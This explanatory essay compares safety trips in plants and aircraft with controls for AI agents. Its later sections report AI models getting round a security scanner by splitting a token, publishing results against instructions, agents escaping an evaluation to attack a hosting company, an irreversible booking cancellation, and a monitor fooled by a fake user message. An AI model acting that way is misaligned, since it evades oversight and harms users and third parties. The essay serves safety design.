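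Pilots also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because most unstable approaches end in uneventful landings. Suppose one continued unstable approach in 1,000 ends badly. A short-haul pilot who flies 400 approaches a year, about 16 of them unstable, could continue every unstable one for 60 years, on average, before one ended badly. After an Embraer 190 landed uneventfully from an unstable approach in Australia, an official quoted in ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* said that the many uneventful landings reinforce "bad practice".

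Managers do little to correct this. Many airlines' monitoring software reports an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, so managers never learn about some approaches that their own rules forbid. Of 53 managers who reported a go-around rate from their company's flight data, 39 gave a figure of 10% or more. Blajev and Curtis think those answers are probably wrong, although a couple of airlines privately told them that crews went around nearly every time. If those airlines' claims are accurate, pilots can follow the rule, and the usual 3% is due to how airlines manage it.

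Many pilots also think the rule is too strict, and they have a point. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. A rule that requires a go-around for every small deviation causes unnecessary go-arounds, much like spurious trips, and pilots learn to disregard it.

Continuing an unstable approach is dangerous, but the size of the risk is uncertain. Blajev and Curtis estimate that decisions to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. In their summary, they get this figure by taking 83% of the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing. But the 83% comes from a study of runway excursions, in which the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, and those make up only about a third of accidents. Applying the 83% to that third gives about 27%. They also cite an analysis that found a share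 above 80% for all approach and landing accidents, though they admit that such studies are somewhat subjective. A more recent notice to British operators, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), puts the chance of a later adverse event at 80 to 100 times higher when a crew continues an unstable approach. Most of these events are hard landings, landings too far down the runway and tail strikes.

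Blajev and Curtis propose changing the rule as well as enforcing it. Airlines would drop criteria that catch only very low-risk approaches and separate the height at which the aircraft must be stable from the point where the crew must decide. The pilot who isn't making the decision would call "unstable" at, say, 500 feet and again every 100 feet, until a fixed point where the call becomes "go around". The calls would continue down to the runway, because about half of landing excursions follow an approach that was stable until the landing itself. Airlines would also set compliance targets and follow up every breach without punishing the crew. Blajev and Curtis think an automatic alert could be the most effective single measure, because an automated system would assess stability instead of the pilots.

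An alert leaves the action to the crew. Making the go-around itself automatic would be harder to justify, because an automatic function might not detect a hazard that makes going around more dangerous than continuing. The British notice allows a captain to continue if there is a specific hazard of this kind, such as a technical fault or another aircraft out of position. It does not accept schedule pressure or lack of confidence in flying the manoeuvre as reasons, and it says that busy airspace alone should not normally be one.

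### Why people are poor monitors, and why designers keep them

An alarm helps only if an operator can pick it out from the others. In July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, or about 25 a minute. Industry guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Floods happen because one fault can disturb many parts of a plant, and each part has its own alarms. The typical 1 in 10 chance that an operator fails to respond correctly can't apply during a flood. Engineers can rank alarms by urgency and silence those that only follow from another, but silencing an alarm is an inhibit and can hide the one that matters.

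Long quiet periods also make it harder for operators to step in. In a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Experiments since the 1940s had shown that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, and to take over, they also need to know what the plant has been doing. Better automation gives them less practice, so Bainbridge argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

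Her argument supports giving people work that keeps them involved, and not relying on them to notice a rare event that a simple sensor could detect. It does not support removing them, because designers leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and those tasks remain after the operator has gone. On this view, the failure to extend the flaps at Detroit and Dallas called for a more reliable automatic warning as well as better checklist discipline.

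People are most valuable when a failure does not match any procedure. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst after takeoff from Singapore, and the debris cut wiring and fuel lines in the wing. The aircraft's computers reported so many faults that the pilots needed about 50 minutes to work through the checklists. They skipped a step that called for moving fuel between tanks because they did not trust the damaged pipes. They landed with all 469 people aboard unhurt, but they were helped by having five pilots in the cockpit and an aircraft that could stay in the air while they worked through the faults.

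## How are trips, bypasses and overrides tested, recorded and answered for?

An automatic trip can be audited because engineers write down beforehand what it should do, and recorders and reports show afterwards what it did. The same applies to bypasses and overrides if the people who use them keep honest records. At a British fuel depot in 2005, a protective function stopped working and nothing in the records showed it.

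### What has to be written down first

The basic document for the pressure vessel's trip is its safety requirements specification, which lists the hazard, the 14 bar setpoint, the valve that must close and how quickly, the required integrity level, the interval between proof tests and the conditions for a reset. Without it, an inspector who finds the valve closing at 15 bar can't tell whether that is a fault.

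A proof-test record should show the state of the equipment before the technician adjusts anything. If a stuck shutdown valve comes free after a few taps with a hammer and the technician writes "passed", the plant loses its only evidence that the vessel was unprotected, and the failure rate used to calculate PFDavg comes out too low.

Change control means that someone who understands the design reviews each change before it happens. An operator tired of spurious trips might ask for a setpoint of 16 bar, reasoning that the vessel can withstand 18. A reviewer would notice that the relief valve also opens at 16 bar, so the plant might vent gas before the trip could prevent it.

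Bypasses need the strictest rules because they disable protection on purpose. A well-run plant requires a written permit that sets an end time and is approved by someone other than the person doing the work. A signal in the control room stays on throughout the bypass, and each shift tells the next about it. IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, allows the plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures reduce the risk enough.

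The time limits have to be short. In the stricter of the earlier calculations, the vessel's trip was allowed to fail once in 900 demands. A trip that never failed but spent ten hours a year in bypass would exceed that allowance, because 1/900 of a year is 9.7 hours. A compensating measure allows a longer bypass. If the plant posts an operator at a separate pressure gauge, beside a hand valve, and that person fails one time in ten, the trip can be bypassed for about four days a year.

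### How Buncefield lost its last protection

On 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot, north of London. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's level gauge stuck while the petrol kept rising. The three alarms that should have warned the supervisors relied on that gauge, so none sounded. An independent switch near the top of the tank should then have shut the pipeline valves, but it also failed, and the tank overflowed at 5:37 a.m.

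More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Shortly after 6 a.m. someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. It injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was nearly empty on a Sunday morning.

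The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the two British regulators responsible for major-hazard sites, traces the switch's failure to how people tested it. The switch had a lever with three positions. The lever was horizontal in normal operation, and raising it simulated a full tank. The lowered position was for testing the same type of switch when it is used to detect a nearly empty tank. On Tank 912 that position had no purpose, and it disabled the switch.

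A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers seem to have thought it was only there to stop tampering, and they never fitted it. After each test, the lever could be left in the lower position or drop into it. Proof-test calculations are based on the assumption that the chance of a hidden fault returns to zero after each test, but here a successful test could leave the switch useless until the next one. The test record would still show a pass if the technician noted only that the alarm circuit had responded.

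In effect the switch was on bypass, without a permit, a time limit or a light in the control room. The other protection on the tank had weaknesses that were easier to see:

| Protection | Why it failed | Why nobody corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | It stuck | Staff often freed it themselves and did not always log the fault |
| Three alarms | They depended on the gauge | Supervisors routinely relied on them to control filling |
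| Independent switch | Nobody had secured the test lever | Site staff and installers did not know what the padlock did |
| Emergency stop on the computer screen | Nobody had ever connected it | Nobody tested it, and several supervisors thought it worked |

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Contractors never established why, and the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck. As the gauge became less trustworthy, staff depended more on the switch, which nobody was checking properly. One supervisor had asked for a second switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

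The site had also knowingly run tanks without a working switch. It used Tank 912 for about three months in 2004 while waiting for a new switch, and ran Tank 911 without one for at least nine months. Even if a switch never fails while fitted, being without it for three months of a year makes the average probability of failure on demand about 0.25, which is too high for even the lowest integrity level.

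The new switch should have gone through change control. The tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, could not be tested in place, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The replacement could be tested, which was an improvement, but this also created a new way to leave the tank unprotected. The depot's own safety report called for a formal review whenever critical equipment was replaced, but nobody carried one out. Auditors had checked that the site had management systems, but not whether anyone used them. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from moving below horizontal, so protection no longer depends on technicians understanding what the padlock is for.

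### From the trip to the regulator

Suppose a US reactor at full power trips because a steam generator is low on water. One fault can set off dozens of signals within a second, so the plant has a sequence-of-events recorder, which records when each relay, breaker or valve changes state, usually to the nearest millisecond. The earliest signals are a good guide to the cause. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed, so the operators did not have those signals when they needed them.

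The best records show the command and its result separately. A log that contains only "close command sent" has the same flaw as the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which went out although the valve was still open.

The owner then has to tell the regulator. eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for telephone reports, and eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* sets the deadline for the written one. For this trip they would be:

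| Deadline | What the owner must report |
|---|---|
| 6 a.m. on 1 March | The trip |
| 10 a.m. on 1 March | The start of the backup water pumps, usually in the same call |
| Immediately, while the event continues | Any worsening, and any plant behaviour that nobody understands |
| 30 April | A full written account |

Plants must report an emergency departure from the licence within one hour, compared with four hours for a trip. Spurious trips must also be reported if the chain reaction was running, as must manual trips. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* explains a notice from the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where operators manually tripped Unit 2 from 25% power when instruments showed a loss of condenser vacuum. The newer Part 53 rules keep the four-hour deadline for a trip, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

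The written report must be clear to a reader who knows nuclear plants but not this one. It gives the times, the cause of each failure or human error if known, what the safety systems did automatically and what people started by hand. It must also list equipment that was already out of service and contributed to the event, so a bypassed channel that made matters worse should appear. It must give the maker and model number of every part that failed, so that other plants can check their own equipment for it. According to an NRC training text, the two purposes of reporting are to share such experience and to help the response to emergencies. Idaho National Laboratory could estimate how often the rods would fail to drop because plants had kept such records since 1984.

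If one pump fails while its redundant partner is available, the owner doesn't have to report that failure alone to the NRC. But the owner must report any single cause that disables two independent channels of a shutdown system, even if the reactor never needed them, a rule aimed at common-cause failures. These rules can miss a slow rise in single failures, which may be visible only in the plant's own maintenance records. The sticking gauge at Buncefield should have been visible in that site's records.

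Aircraft carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. On recent US airliners, the data recorder stores at least 88 kinds of measurement and keeps the last 25 hours. Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, which landed safely, but nobody disconnected the voice recorder in time and it recorded over the event. Recordings also have to be examined to be useful. The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 was carrying data that showed MCAS pushing the nose down the night before, but nobody had examined it when the next crew took off.

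### Who decides that the reactor may restart

A post-trip review has to establish why the reactor tripped and whether everything that should have responded did. Reviewers can easily answer the first question and neglect the second. At Salem on 22 February 1983, the plant computer's printout showed that the breakers had not opened on the automatic signal, which arrived before the operator's manual trip. The staff who reviewed the trip missed this, and the plant restarted with two defective breakers. They found the evidence only after the breakers failed again three days later.

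That July the NRC told every reactor owner to describe its procedure for reviewing unplanned shutdowns. The procedure had to specify who does the review, their qualifications, how they compare the plant's recorded behaviour with what they expected, and the criteria for restarting. If the reviewers couldn't identify the cause, the NRC said, an independent group, such as the plant's safety review committee, should consider the event before anyone authorised a restart. The NRC also asked for guidelines on preserving physical evidence, since a technician who cleans a sticky breaker may remove the evidence of why it stuck.

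The plant's management normally authorises the restart based on this review, and a senior licensed operator must be at the plant while the reactor recovers from the unplanned shutdown. The owner does not need the NRC's consent to restart after an ordinary trip, but the NRC can keep the plant shut after a serious one. It let Salem restart only after about two months.

Leaving ordinary restarts to the owner has an obvious weakness, because the owner can lose around a million dollars for each day a large reactor stands idle. But the owner knows the plant best, and NRC inspectors based at the site can look at the same printouts. The arrangement seems reasonable for a trip with a plain cause, but it depends heavily on reviewers admitting when they haven't found one.

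### Keeping learning apart from blame

People are less likely to tell the truth about a mistake if what they say will be used to punish them. Under international aviation rules, therefore, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the NTSB investigates and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone or change a rule. The FAA, which can do both, is often among the organisations the NTSB criticises. US law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

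Voluntary reports can reveal a danger earlier than investigations, which start after something has gone badly wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too soon on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach chart and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to pass the warning to other airlines.

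The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate breaches. The system has received more than two million reports, but they can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report.

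At Buncefield, the prosecution delayed the publication of some lessons from the explosion. An independent board finished its investigation in 2008 but could not publish all it knew about the underlying causes because the criminal case was still in progress. The Competent Authority published the missing information in 2011, more than five years after the explosion. Other depots already had the board's recommendations by then, but they had waited years for some of the reasons behind them. The prosecution was still valuable, because a system devoted only to learning would have let the companies go unpunished.

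### The operator in the crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that people tend to blame whoever was closest to the controls. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of a technical system they had little real control over. Two of her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447.

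The usual reply is that others besides operators have legal duties. An airline's certificate requires it to train its crews. A manufacturer with a regulator-approved aircraft design must follow up dangerous defects after delivery. A reactor's owner is responsible for the whole plant, and the NRC warns that people who knowingly supply it with parts or services may face enforcement action themselves. At Buncefield, the company that operated the site left daily management to Total, the French oil company, but could not transfer its legal obligations.

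Flight 447 is a good test of this reply because the crew plainly made mistakes after losing their airspeed readings. A Paris court tried Air France and Airbus for involuntary manslaughter and cleared both in 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court thought the companies had been imprudent in some respects but found no certain causal link with the crash.

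On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". According to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that the pilots' actions were part of. The appeal court found that Airbus had underestimated the airspeed sensor problem and had not properly informed airlines, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots. These faults are closely related to the duties that come with a design approval and an airline certificate.

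The judgment shows that a court can look beyond the last people to touch the controls, though it came seventeen years after the crash. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, which Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* puts at a few minutes' revenue. The father of one victim complained that no executive had been held accountable. Both companies are appealing to France's highest court, and Airbus (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. The Flight 447 verdict isn't an isolated case, since the Spanish airline Swiftair received the same maximum fine in September over a 2014 crash in the Sahel, as allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports.

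At Buncefield, the companies were held to account sooner. The authorities charged five firms but none of the supervisors on duty, and all five firms had been convicted by July 2010. The court fined Total £2.6 million, the operating company £1.45 million, and the switch's manufacturer and the contractor that installed it £1,000 each.

Elish is therefore right that the human operator is blamed first, and often right that the public keeps remembering the operator as the one at fault. Her argument describes the law less well, at least where a licence or an approval names the firm as responsible. Without such a document, the operator has much less evidence that the firm is responsible.

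### When somebody attacks the safety system

All of these records rest on the assumption that failures are accidental. Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was used in a deliberate attack. Niedermaier's *Safety Instrumented Systems* (2026), a teaching note on industrial security, describes it as the first known malware designed to attack safety instrumented systems. The attackers moved from the company's ordinary network to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and from there they could alter the controllers. If they had succeeded, they might have been able to cause a dangerous condition with the trips already disabled.

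The plant's engineers misread an early warning. In June, a safety controller shut down part of the plant, but the engineers found no sign of an attack and the plant went back into operation. In August, a check between redundant processors failed in several controllers, and they tripped to the safe state, as designed. Investigators then found the malware. The fail-safe design exposed the attack only because the attackers had made a mistake. The NRC wrote its 1983 instructions for situations like the one after the June shutdown, when nobody could fully explain the trip.

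An attacker is also a far worse common cause of failure than heat or a badly calibrated gauge. The β in the reliability formulas is the share of accidental failures that affect every channel. An intruder who can change one controller will try to change them all, so β can't be used to estimate the damage from an attack.

The safety system therefore has to be separate from the control system in the routes by which people can change it, as well as in its sensors and power supplies. Niedermaier recommends separate networks and engineering staff, a log of every change, and a physical key that blocks reprogramming. The Saudi plant's controllers had such a key, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. As with the lever at Buncefield, technicians had to return the key to its protective position after use. Leaving it in the other position was a bypass, and an alarm would have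 flagged it as one.

Plants can also keep a layer that no network message can reach, such as a spring-loaded relief valve or a hand switch wired directly to a reactor's breakers. Under the reporting rule, as published by FindLaw, owners of US reactors have one hour to tell the NRC about a cyber attack that has impaired a safety function, compared with four hours for a trip.

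## What would a trip look like for an AI agent, and what exists today?

A trip for an AI agent would be a small, separate program that compares the agent's actions with preset limits and cuts off the agent's ability to act when the agent exceeds one. Developers have built some of the parts, such as agents that ask for permission and monitors that can pause a session that seems to be going wrong. But most of these mechanisms depend on a person or another AI model making a judgment at the time, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already set in motion.

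### A trip for a payment agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with an order and a delivery record, and instructs the bank to pay. On a normal day it makes about 40 payments averaging £2,500, or £100,000 in all. All figures for this company are illustrative. The agent could pay the same invoices repeatedly, misread an amount, or pay a fraudster who has sent in false bank details for a supplier.

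The simplest protection is to give the agent less to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks. If an invoice matches its order exactly and the supplier's bank account hasn't changed for a year, an ordinary program can pay it. Plant engineers prefer inherently safe processes for the same reason.

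For the remaining invoices, the company puts a payment gateway between the agent and the bank. Only the gateway holds the key that signs payment instructions. A checker, a short program on a separate machine, compares each proposed instruction with the limits before the gateway signs it.

| What the checker measures | Normal value | Limit | Action beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of one payment | Under £10,000 | £25,000 | Hold that payment for a person |
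| Payment to a new bank account | One or two a week | None without approval | Hold that payment for a person |
| New accounts proposed in 24 hours | 0 or 1 | 2 | Trip |
| Payments in one hour | Up to 10 | 20 | Trip |
| Total paid in 24 hours | £100,000 | £200,000 | Trip |

Holding one payment lets the agent continue with the others, while a trip stops them all. The company needs both, because with only the £25,000 limit, an agent could make 40 payments of £24,900 and send out almost £1 million. MCAS had the same weakness, because Boeing limited each movement of the stabilizer but not the total.

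The checker must take its readings from somewhere the agent can't alter. It reads the amount and account number from the payment instruction, and the list of accounts already paid from the bank. If it relied on a "supplier verified" box that the agent could tick, one mistake by the agent would both cause the bad payment and disable the check, as the stuck transmitter did on the pressure vessel. The checker should also ignore the text of the invoice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers plant instructions in emails and web pages to hijack agents that read them. A program that only compares numbers is not open to this kind of attack.

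The design can also be fail-safe, in the same way as a de-energize-to-trip system. The checker gives the gateway a one-minute permit and keeps renewing it. If the checker crashes or its connection breaks, the permit expires and the gateway stops signing.

The bank account limits the agent's authority. The gateway's key works only on a dedicated account with no overdraft, which finance staff top up to £250,000 each morning. If the agent, checker and gateway all fail, the company can lose at most that day's balance. An automatic top-up would remove this limit.

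Staff can test the trip by submitting dummy invoices that exceed the limits and confirming that no instruction reaches the bank. Suppose that about once every two years, a software update breaks the checker's comparison but leaves the checker running. With a weekly test, the λτ/2 formula gives about a one in 200 chance that the trip fails when the company needs it. With a yearly test, the chance is more than one in five.

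### Payments that are already on their way

At 2 p.m. the agent proposes its 21st payment in an hour, and the checker trips. The gateway has already signed 20 instructions.

| Where the instruction is | Number | If staff only halt the agent | What the safe state requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the gateway, unsigned | 1 | It may go out when the gateway restarts | The gateway keeps it on hold |
| In the bank's overnight batch | 9 | The bank pays it tonight | Someone cancels or suspends it before the cut-off |
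| Scheduled for next week | 3 | The bank pays it next week | Someone suspends it |
| Paid instantly | 8 | The supplier or fraudster has the money | Staff check it and ask the bank to recall it if wrong |

Halting the agent stops none of the 20. An opinion article in Gulf News makes this point with a similar example and adds that people could see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. A tripped reactor poses a comparable problem because its fuel keeps producing decay heat.

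The safe state for this company is therefore that no new payment instructions go out, every unpaid instruction is on hold, and staff have a list of the payments that went through. The gateway can refuse to sign instructions without outside help, but cancelling the overnight batch requires a working connection to the bank. Cancellation is therefore active protection in HSE's terms, and the company has to arrange and test it beforehand. The company could also send every first payment to a new account through the overnight batch, which would leave several hours to catch a fraud.

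Payments are a favourable case because most suppliers can wait a day for their money, but other actions leave nothing to put on hold. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount press reports of an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up a gym-class waiting list. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the front. The user immediately told it to restore the booking, but it could not.

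As on the pressure vessel, the trip must stay in force until a person resets it, because the hourly count returns to zero an hour after the agent stops, whether or not anyone has found the cause. The company might let the finance manager reset the trip, but not the team that runs the agent. The reset should happen only after staff have found the cause and accounted for all 20 payments. For each instruction, the log should show the readings, the limits in force, the checker's version and its decision. It should record the bank's confirmation separately, because a signed instruction is not proof of a payment. The agent should be unable to edit any part of the log.

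### Permission prompts and session pauses

The most familiar control on agents is the permission prompt, in which the agent stops and asks its user for approval before a sensitive action, such as deleting files. The prompt holds one action, with a person in place of the checker.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But if a user sees 100 prompts a day and one in 500 is dangerous, the user will meet a dangerous one about once a week, after approving hundreds of harmless ones, and people are poor at watching for such rare dangers. Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes.

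Anthropic's alternative has a second AI model judge each action and block those that look unsafe. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops and hands the decision back to the user. These limits are setpoints, fixed in advance and easy to audit, but the model's judgments are less dependable. In Anthropic's own test, the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. A safety function that failed that often would probably not qualify for even the lowest integrity level.

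Another weakness of checking actions one at a time is that a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got round a security scanner that had blocked its use of a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and may let the work continue.

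Pausing is a bounded action, but the trigger is a judgment about the model's behaviour, and OpenAI gives no setpoint for it. The reset is also weaker than in the payment example, because the person who wants the task finished also decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and judged all the missed ones low in severity, but it published no rates. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before running. A plant engineer would count this as a failure of the protection because only a lucky timeout stopped the command.

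The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often. Every trip designer faces pressure to reduce interruptions, and a well-run plant would put such an adjustment through change control.

### Britain's advice on pulling the plug

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 about running agents, and formal guidance will later replace it. The advice followed several incidents in which agents did things nobody had approved.

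Much of the advice would support a trip like the payment company's. As summarised by Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it tells organisations to:

- decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and write down "red lines" it must not cross
- block network connections by default and allow only those the task requires
- give each agent its own identity, with the fewest permissions and the shortest-lived credentials that will work
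- use a proxy that adds credentials to a request without showing them to the agent, as the payment gateway does
- store logs so that nobody can alter them, where possible

The NCSC also warns against relying on prompts alone. An agent working for a long time may lose an instruction when the software compresses its earlier context, so critical instructions may need repeating. A limit enforced by a separate checker still applies if the agent loses the instruction.

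If someone detects or reports an incident, the NCSC wants the organisation to be able to "pull the plug" at once. Besides ending the agent's own process, staff may have to cut its network access and its connection to the computers that run the model. This is closer to an emergency stop button than to a trip, because somebody must first notice that something is wrong. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are there to notice.

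### A simple monitor with a fallback

Engineers had a version of this problem long before AI agents, when they wanted to use controllers too complicated to verify. They use runtime assurance, in which the complicated controller normally runs the system while a simple, verifiable monitor checks the system's state. If the system gets close to a state from which a simple backup controller could not recover, the monitor switches to the backup. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Auto GCAS on the F-16 works in much the same way, with the human pilot as the unverifiable controller.

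The monitor has to switch while the backup still has room to work. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose backup is to brake. The distance it needs is:

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the robot's speed, τ is the delay before it starts to brake and a is its deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If a pallet blocks its view and only 0.8 metres can be confirmed clear, the monitor must intervene, even if the AI model assigns high confidence to its route. The formula doesn't help if the robot's map is out of date, so Or wants a separate check on whether the readings are reliable enough to act on.

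For the payment company, the backup could be the ordinary program that pays exact matches, with staff handling the rest. Most suppliers would still be paid on time during a trip, so managers would be less likely to reset it too early. The staff would, however, need enough practice to take over.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which extends runtime assurance to AI agents. Before each consequential action, the system checks a set of mandatory gates, such as whether the information is current and whether any required reviewer has approved. If any gate fails or returns no result, the system must retry, use another component, ask a person, wait or stop. If no qualified reviewer can respond in time, it waits or stops and never approves the action by default. An approval lapses if what was approved changes, so an agent could not get a payment approved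 and then edit the account number.

The alternative is to combine warning signs into a score and block the action if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the payment company gives a new bank account a weight of 0.5, an unusual amount 0.3 and an unusual time 0.2, and blocks payments that score 0.6 or more. A fraudster with a new account who asks for a normal amount at a normal time scores 0.5 and gets paid. The company could lower the threshold to 0.2, but then any one sign would block the payment, so the score would work like a set of separate gates. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, the two methods agree in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Reactor protection works like the gates, since high pressure alone triggers a trip even if every other reading is perfect.

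He tested both methods on 174 invented cases in which a programming agent proposed to change a file. With weights and a threshold taken from a published example, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, and all 24 that needed human review. After tuning in hindsight, the score did as well as the gates. A model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the design, and the gates let through 35 of the 79 bad ones, or 44%. No gate measured what was wrong with those 35, just as a pressure trip can't detect a chemical leak. The tests are a fair demonstration of the logic, but Zabolotnii acknowledges that they don't establish safety in real use.

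An AI model could serve as a more flexible sensor and catch some of what fixed gates miss. Lu and Bengio propose a predictor that estimates the consequences of an action, with separate software comparing the estimates with preset thresholds. They would train the predictor in a way that doesn't reward it for influencing events. But such a sensor can be misled in ways a pressure transmitter can't. Zabolotnii cites a research system that halted any action an AI monitor scored at 3 out of 10 or above. When testers added a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 attempts scored below the threshold.

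Research on how long any of these checks remain valid is scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. It puts 105 mainly under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time, as an agent's memory, software and surroundings change. These counts measure the amount of research, not its quality, and a single reviewer screened the papers. The payment company would face this problem within a year or two. Its limits would cause constant spurious trips if its business doubled, and would allow too much if it shrank.

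### When developers stopped their own systems

Developers have also chosen to pause whole systems, much as an operator trips a reactor by hand. From what is publicly known, they were mostly reacting to events rather than to limits set beforehand.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access after several incidents, including one in which the model published results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only internally. It restored limited access after building new tests and the sequence monitor. In its account, OpenAI describes the incidents that led to the pause but does not mention a threshold that required one.

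In a larger and longer failure reported by Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents in a security evaluation were communicating without authorisation and reaching the internet. The team did not recognise what this meant, and evaluations continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July. By then about 700 agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

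Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports that in August OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, until it could meet standards for alignment, security and monitoring. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reported a two-week pause for a model called Astra and said a larger training run was also on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The company had conditions for restarting, but it appears to have relied on judgment to decide when to stop.

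Reactor operators may also use their judgment to trip the plant before any reading reaches its setpoint. An automatic limit doesn't have to anticipate an agent's behaviour if it applies to the effects of that behaviour. This matters because OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and nobody could have written a rule about agents leaving each other messages in a software package service. In an evaluation that is supposed to be isolated, a rule could stop the run on any connection beyond the approved package sources, whatever the agent was trying to do. Such a rule might have stopped the evaluations in May, but it would have needed a sensor on the package service's own connections, because the agents got out through that service.

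OpenAI now has at least one rule closer to a trip. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's staff should pause the activity after the most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default of stopping, like the clocks in a reactor's technical specifications. But a severe alert about an agent, unlike a broken backup pump, may mean the harm has begun. In 30 minutes, the payment agent could send 20 payments of just under £10,000 without crossing any of its limits. Its owner would do better to hold all payments as soon as the alert sounds and release them if the alert proves false.

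## Which assumptions behind a trip fail for AI agents?

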